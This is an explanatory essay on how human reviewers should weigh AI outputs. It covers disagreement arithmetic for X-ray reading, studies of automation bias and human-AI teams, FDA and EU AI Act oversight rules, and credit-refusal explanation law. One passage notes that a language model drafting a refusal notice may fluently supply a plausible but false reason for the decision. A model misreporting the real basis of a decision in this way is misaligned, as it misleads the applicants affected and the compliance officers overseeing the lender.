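Suppose the program is right on 95% of X-rays, the radiologist is right on 85%, and their errors are independent. On a yes-or-no question, they disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong:

program right, radiologist wrong: 0.95 × 0.15 = 0.1425

program wrong, radiologist right: 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.0425

They therefore disagree on 18.5% of X-rays, and the program is right in 0.1425 / 0.185, or 77%, of those disagreements.

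Suppose the X-ray shows a misshapen bone, and the hospital knows that the program is right only half the time on such bones, as the Adelaide audit suggested about the network it examined. If the radiologist is still right 85% of the time, the two products become 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 and 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425, and the program is right in 15% of disagreements.

When the radiologist and the program disagree, the one that is more accurate on that kind of case is more likely to be right. She can therefore override the program on misshapen bones if she has good evidence that it does worse on them than she does, even without a precise error rate. If misshapen bones confuse her too, she should escalate.

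To compare ways of overriding the program, suppose it reads 1,000 X-rays, 40 of which show misshapen bones. It is right on 20 of those 40 and on 930 of the other 960, so its overall accuracy is still 95%.

| What the radiologist does when she disagrees | Correct decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Always accepts the program's answer | 950 |
| Always overrides it | 850 |
| Overrides it in half of the disagreements, chosen at random | 900 |
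| Overrides it when she feels uneasy | 933 |
| Overrides it only for misshapen bones | 964 |

The fourth row assumes that she feels uneasy in 60% of the disagreements where the program is wrong and 30% of those where it is right. Her unease is then evidence that the program is wrong, but acting on it still does more harm than good. The program is right in about 142 disagreements and wrong in about 42, so her unease would have to be more than 3.4 times as common when the program is wrong for overriding to help. That is less likely when the program uses an unfamiliar strategy, because its right answers often feel as odd as its wrong ones.

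Unease is a better reason to escalate. In this example, she feels uneasy about 68 disagreements, and the program is wrong in 37% of them. If a CT scan always settles the question, scanning those 68 patients and otherwise accepting the program's answer gives about 976 correct decisions.

She may also have information that the program lacks. If the patient's records show that someone uploaded the wrong X-ray, the program's 95% accuracy no longer applies, and she can override the output even if it doesn't match a documented failure mode.

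### Shared errors, rare diseases and unequal costs

The radiologist and the program may find the same X-rays difficult, so their errors may overlap more than they would by chance. Suppose that in every 100 cases the program makes 5 errors and the radiologist makes 15, and that they share 4. Then only the program is wrong in 1 case and only the radiologist is wrong in 11, so the program is right in 92% of their disagreements. If they share no errors, the figure is 75%. On misshapen bones, the program is right in between 0% and 23% of disagreements, depending on the overlap.

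Overlap therefore changes how confident the radiologist should be, but not which reading she should accept. It also makes agreement between her and the AI weaker evidence that both are right, as it would for any two readers.

The 77% is also an average over two kinds of disagreement, which can differ greatly when the disease is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a fracture, and the program and the radiologist are each as accurate on fractured hips as on healthy ones.

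| | Patients with a fracture | Patients without | Program is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program reports a fracture, radiologist doesn't | 14 | 38 | 27% |
| Radiologist reports a fracture, program doesn't | 4 | 128 | 97% |

The program's 5% error rate on 900 healthy hips produces 45 false alarms. So when it reports a fracture and the radiologist doesn't, the patient is probably healthy, even though the program is more accurate overall than the radiologist. A hospital should use its own records to calculate these figures separately for each kind of disagreement.

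A reviewer should sometimes act on the less likely answer. Suppose missing a fracture is ten times as bad as doing a CT scan. In the first row, sending the patient home has an expected loss of 0.27 × 10, or 2.7 scans, so the radiologist should order the scan even though she is probably right. In the second row, the expected loss is about 0.3 scans, so she should accept the program's answer. If missing a fracture were 50 times as bad as doing a scan, she should order one in both rows.

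### Research that makes reviewers more confident

These calculations assume that reviewers can follow a rule, but people who know that a system is usually right find it hard to recognise when it's wrong. For *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a probability for each option, saw GPT-4's answer, and revised their probabilities. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online before giving a final answer. The researchers told them that the model was usually but not always right, and it was right on 75% of the questions.

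Half the participants also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. These participants were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, so the lists didn't help. Both groups would have done slightly better by accepting every answer without research.

Researching the question also made people more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less in those cases, so they did learn something from the research. But many treated finding no contradiction as proof that the answer was right. One participant, who had found nothing to settle a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

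A search that finds nothing wrong is weak evidence that an answer is right if such searches usually miss errors. Suppose 20 minutes of research exposes 30% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. If an answer was 75% likely to be right before the search, it is 81% likely to be right when the search finds nothing wrong. Experts judged that only 39% of GPT-4's research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, so those questions may have made errors harder to find.

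In an earlier experiment by the same team, 192 people questioned a language model freely before answering. The model alone scored 75%, and people who used it scored 69%. Others first read arguments that a model had written for both options, and scored 73%. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the longer version of the paper, reports that reading both arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. A reviewer could easily try this, although it didn't raise people's scores above the model's.

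In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people working with a language model outscored both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations about general-knowledge questions. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong, so longer questioning didn't seem to explain the higher scores. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That is sensible, but it stops helping once the model can correctly answer every question the reviewer can.

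None of these participants had to be experts, and the models are now very old. A specialist might find errors that a freelancer can't, but clinicians have trouble too.

### Heat maps in the clinic

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They saw two cases without AI, then three with predictions from a reasonably accurate model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes one biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over.

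The researchers randomly assigned about half the clinicians to see a heat map of the chest X-ray with each prediction. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

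The biased models did much more harm than the standard model did good. Heat maps reduced that harm by only 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so a modest benefit remains possible. This was a fairly easy test of heat maps, because those for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who recognized that these features were irrelevant could have discounted the prediction.

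With a heat map, the clinician has to work out during a single case that the highlighted bone means the model is responding to age. With a warning such as "this model overestimates pneumonia in patients over 80", she would know when to distrust the model without having to infer it. The study didn't test such warnings, so it's unclear how much they would help.

Heat maps may add little even when the model isn't biased. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The last increase was not statistically significant. The surgeons always read the scans in that order, so the first gain might partly reflect practice or a second look.

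### People and AI together

These results fit a broader pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compared different kinds of task using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. A g of 0.5 usually counts as medium-sized.

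People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues compare two tasks from one study. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People were right about the reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. For the birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, reviewers will be least able to spot errors in the systems that outperform them most.

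Newer AI hasn't removed the problem. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the same team's October 2026 update, covers generative AI and is based on 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on far less evidence, because only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI's own score. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage.

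Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis but were associated with larger gains over people alone in the 2026 analysis. Those gains don't necessarily show that explanations help people find errors. An explanation that merely persuades people to accept more answers will also raise their scores if the AI is usually right.

Explanations may help reviewers more if the reviewers also get feedback on their decisions. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) reanalyses the papers behind the 2024 result. Explanations were associated with the person and AI together outperforming either alone when participants learned whether their decisions had been right, but with doing worse than the better of the two when they didn't. The studies differed in other ways too, so this is only suggestive, but it's a good reason to show reviewers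 the outcomes of their own cases.

Overall, the evidence supports having reviewers check for documented failure modes and missing facts, and escalate the cases that worry them, rather than judge every answer afresh. The 2026 analysis offers some support, since combinations of people and AI did better when the two handled different parts of a task, although this could reflect other differences between the studies.

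### Clinical software with a reviewable basis

A patient with a suspected fracture may need only an accurate output. In other settings, the law also requires a basis that someone can review, or gives the person affected a right to an explanation.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates clinical software as a medical device unless it meets four criteria. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), FDA guidance issued on January 29, recommends that developers meet this criterion by describing in plain language what information the software uses, how it works, what data it was built on and how well it did in testing. The software should also alert the clinician to missing or unexpected patient information.

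One FDA example is software that suggests what to do after a mammogram, based on the radiologist's report and the patient's records. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and state its purpose and overall performance. It still fails because the clinician can't tell which parts of the record it used, whether the training cases resemble her patients, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

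The FDA regulates software that fails this criterion as a device rather than banning it. Programs that analyse X-rays or ECGs are devices anyway, however well their output can be explained, because they fail another criterion, which excludes software that analyses images or signals. The criteria reflect both sides of the dispute over reliability and explanation, since developers can either give a basis for the output that clinicians can review or accept closer regulation.

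The guidance also deals with automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. Because this bias grows when people are in a hurry, the FDA doesn't accept that clinicians can independently review software for urgent decisions, such as a sepsis alarm. The guidance isn't legally binding. A clear description of the software also wouldn't necessarily have helped the clinicians the biased model misled.

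### Oversight and explanation in Europe

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, and disregard or reverse that output. The article doesn't require them to know the reason for every output, so a documented list of failure modes would help them meet the article's aims.

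These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, moved their start date to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit assessment. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices, the start date is August 2, 2028.

The text in activeMind.legal's *Article 86* lets an affected person ask for an explanation if an organisation used a high-risk system's output in a decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. When asked, the organisation must explain the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A bank, for instance, would have to disclose whether a loan officer had weighed other evidence or simply accepted the score.

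Article 86 has formally applied since August 2, 2026, the general date in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, because the amendment didn't postpone it. But its present effect is doubtful. Under the amended transitional rules, if a high-risk system was in use before the postponed duties begin, the Act covers it only if its design changes significantly after they begin. On a literal reading, this exempts the systems that banks and employers use today. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

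EU data protection law already provides a stronger right. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract after an automated credit assessment. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to reach the result. The Court suggested that explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation would not be. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer can see.

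This right covers automated decisions, but a company can't necessarily avoid it by adding a human reviewer. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

### Refused credit in the United States

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires American lenders to give refused applicants the specific principal reasons for the refusal, at least on request. Telling an applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. Under the official commentary, a lender must disclose the factor that actually led to the refusal even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The commentary's example is the age of the applicant's car.

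The commentary also suggests ways to identify the principal reasons. In one of them, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose the pass mark is 80:

| Factor | Applicant | Average for people who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 34 | 4 |
| Length of credit history | 12 | 26 | 14 |
| Age of car | 8 | 20 | 12 |
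| Total | 50 | 80 | 30 |

The notice should name the applicant's short credit history and old car. A lender who wrote "short credit history and low income" would be replacing a real reason, the old car, with one that only sounds better.

A neural network's decision is harder to explain because its factors don't simply add up. The model might refuse only applicants with both a short credit history and an old car, so changing either fact would reverse the decision. The lender can rerun the application with one fact changed at a time, then with pairs of facts changed, and list the changes that affect the result. This also produces the kind of information the EU Court suggested. But the lender must use the same version of the model that made the decision and avoid impossible combinations, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years of credit history. If the lender still can't identify the principal reasons,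 it can't write an accurate notice and shouldn't use the model to refuse credit.

### The danger of a familiar substitute

Giving an applicant a false but familiar reason can harm them directly. Suppose a lender refuses a woman a loan because of her car's age but writes "insufficient income". She takes a second job, applies again, and is refused again. The false notice may also conceal discrimination. If a car's age mostly reflects where its owner lives, and neighbourhoods differ by race, a compliance officer who reads only about income has no reason to investigate.

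A lender can substitute a plausible reason for the model's actual one without meaning to. A loan officer who sees the refusal first will look through the file for something that supports it, and will usually find it. A language model asked to draft the notice can do the same more fluently. The lender should check every stated reason against the scoring model. If the notice cites low income, for example, the lender should confirm that a higher income would have changed the result.

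A lawyer's duty depends on how she uses the output. If a program finds an argument that no one in her firm would have thought of, she can put it to a court once she has checked the authorities and found it sound, because the judge will rule on the argument and not on how she found it. But if a program gives her client a 20% chance of winning and she can't tell why, she has no argument to check. She can tell the client that the figure is a statistical forecast, explain how accurate such forecasts have been in similar cases, and give her own view of the case. She shouldn't invent a legal weakness to explain the number.

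When a model rates a company as likely to default but its accounts look healthy, an analyst may search the accounts until he finds a worrying figure, then report the figure and the rating as two separate warnings. His manager will be too confident that the company will default, because the analyst wouldn't have picked out that figure without the rating. The analyst should write down his own estimate before seeing the model's, and report both. If he can't explain the difference, he should report that too.

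### Keeping a record

The reviewer should record her own answer and her confidence in it before looking at the system's output. She should also note the system's version and operating point, since a failure mode in one version may be absent from the next. The remaining steps depend on whether she accepts, overrides or escalates the output.

| Decision | What to record at the time | What to check later |
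|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Whether she agreed, and if not, why she gave way | A random sample, including cases where she and the system agreed |
| Overridden | The documented failure mode, or the fact that the system lacked | The outcome of every case, where possible |
| Escalated | What worried her, who will decide and by when, and what happens in the meantime | The outcome, and whether the new evidence changed the decision |

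If the person affected has a right to an explanation, the record should also contain the reason given and the test that showed it was the real reason.

The random sample matters because the reviewer and the system don't disagree when they make the same error. If 300 agreed cases contained no errors, the rule of three would put the rate of shared errors below about 1%. The true answer for each sampled case has to come from an independent source, because a second look at the same X-ray could repeat the mistake.

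Once outcomes are known, the hospital can compare the grounds for overriding. Suppose that over a year its radiologists override the program 40 times because of misshapen bones and are right 33 times. They also override it 60 times because an answer felt wrong and are right 18 times. The hospital should keep misshapen bones as a ground for overriding and have radiologists escalate cases where an answer only feels wrong. It should also check whether the 18 correct overrides have anything in common, because they may belong to an undocumented failure mode.
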